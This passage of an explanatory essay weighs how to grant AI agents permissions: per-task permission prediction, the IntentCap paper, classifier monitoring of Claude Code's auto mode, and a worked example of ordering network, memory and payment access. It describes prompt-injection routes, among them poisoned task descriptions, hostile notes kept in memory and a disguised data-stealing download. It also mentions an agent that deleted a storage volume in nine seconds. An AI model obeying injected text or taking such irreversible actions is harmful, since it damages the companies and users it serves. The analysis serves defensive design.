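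Noyan measured how much difference this makes at a fictional company with 15 permissions, such as reading a database or emailing outsiders. Each permission counted for one, two or three points according to its risk, and an agent with all of them had 31 points of exposure. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions reduced the average to 22.35 points, 27.9% below 31. Adding a small language model that predicted the permissions for each task reduced it to 4.85 points, 84.4% below 31.

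Those cuts include permissions that the agents needed. In the combined system, 23 of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one required permission, so the agent would have had to ask for it or give up. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a required permission, and that on average at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be ones the task needed (a precision of 0.90). No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, left 11% of tasks without a required permission in its standard setting, but it granted more unneeded permissions.

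All the tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how the system would perform against an attacker. Noyan expects an attacker who poisons a task description to get whatever permissions they request in it, up to the department's limit. This matters for an assistant that starts work automatically when an email arrives, because a stranger may have written part of the task.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes limiting that danger with IntentCap, a system that issues short-lived permissions based on the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tool's description and the environment. Each source controls only certain details and can narrow the permission but never widen it. For example, a hotel's email could supply the amount for an expense claim but couldn't choose where to send the receipts. A language model drafts the permission,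 and ordinary software checks it before the action takes effect. In the paper's tests, IntentCap blocked the violations without rejecting legitimate actions.

Issuing access per task would shorten the time in which an attacker could use the trifecta, and would remove the stale permissions that caused problems for the procurement agent. It works less well for memory, which is only useful if it lasts from one task to the next. The company can choose which memories to load for each task, but a hostile note may still be in memory when a later task needs it. Someone would also still have to decide the order in which to grant access, by choosing which kinds of task the assistant may take on first.

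### Wide access under close monitoring

The last approach is to give the agent nearly everything at once and have software stop dangerous actions. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code comes close to this. In Anthropic's study, auto mode's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. According to Willison, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in that mode.

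If monitoring works that well, granting access in stages may have more drawbacks than benefits. An agent given all its access at the start can do useful work from the first day, and people can see how it behaves with the access it will have in normal use. They also avoid having to approve hundreds of harmless requests, a job they do badly.

The 720 attempts used only 72 different scenarios. Even if every attempt had been an independent trial, finding no successful attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and attackers can try many times. Willison would like independent confirmation, and describes an attack that might get through. A software package could tell the agent to download "model files" before running its tests, which would look like an ordinary part of the job, but the program used for the download would steal data.

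Monitoring also has to block harmful calls before they run. The PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume in nine seconds, so a warning that reached an engineer a minute later would only have helped with the recovery. Disclosures and other irreversible actions can't be undone if the monitor misses them. Willison finds auto mode better than constant approval requests, but still wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

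### An example with numbers

The numbers below illustrate how a dangerous combination affects the best order. Nobody has measured them.

A company gives its assistant network, memory and payment access in three stages, one per stage, and each stays on once granted. The chance of a serious error is 4% in the first stage, 2% in the second and 1% in the third, because the assistant and its supervisors learn from experience. An error causes an unrecoverable loss of 10 if the network is on, 40 if memory is on and 100 if payments are on. If several are on, the losses add up.

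Starting with the smallest loss, the company turns on the network, then memory, then payments:

- Stage 1: 4% of 10 = 0.4
- Stage 2: 2% of 50 = 1.0
- Stage 3: 1% of 150 = 1.5

Granting the least harmful access first is the best rule here. Its expected loss is 2.9, compared with 8.3 for the reverse order, in which the largest possible loss coincides with the highest error rate.

We now add a loss of 200 whenever network and memory are both on, because secrets and hostile instructions can pass between them.

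| Order | Expected loss, grants judged singly | Expected loss with the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Network, memory, payments | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| Network, payments, memory | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Memory, network, payments | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| Memory, payments, network | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Payments, network, memory | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Payments, memory, network | 8.3 | 10.3 |

The best order is now network, payments, memory. Payments are riskier than memory on its own, but granting them before memory means the agent doesn't have both network and memory until the error rate has fallen to 1%. This order is better than smallest first for any combined loss above 60, not only for 200.

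The model's most important assumption is that experience with one grant reduces errors with the next. If it doesn't, the error rate for each grant, and for the combination, might start at 4% and fall to 2% and then 1%. Every order would then have the same expected loss over the first three stages of each, 24.5 (7% of 350). A company that had learned nothing about payments from months of supervised browsing would gain only a delay by putting payments second. It is uncertain whether such evidence carries over even for much smaller steps, such as from drafting an email to sending one.

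The model also leaves out the benefits of access, so it implies that the company should grant nothing at all. It treats the combined loss as the same whichever grant came first, although six months of stored secrets would make the loss larger if memory came first. And it treats failures as accidents that become rarer with practice, whereas an attacker may improve along with the assistant or wait until the company has granted every kind of access.

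Even if all the assumptions hold, the order affects only the first two stages. From the third stage onwards, the expected loss is 3.5 per stage whatever the order. Choosing the best order instead of smallest first reduces the total expected loss by 2.8, which is less than the expected loss from one more stage with everything on. If the company instead prevented the assistant from reading or adding to memory in any session that used the network, the combined loss would disappear and the expected loss in each later stage would be at most 1.5.
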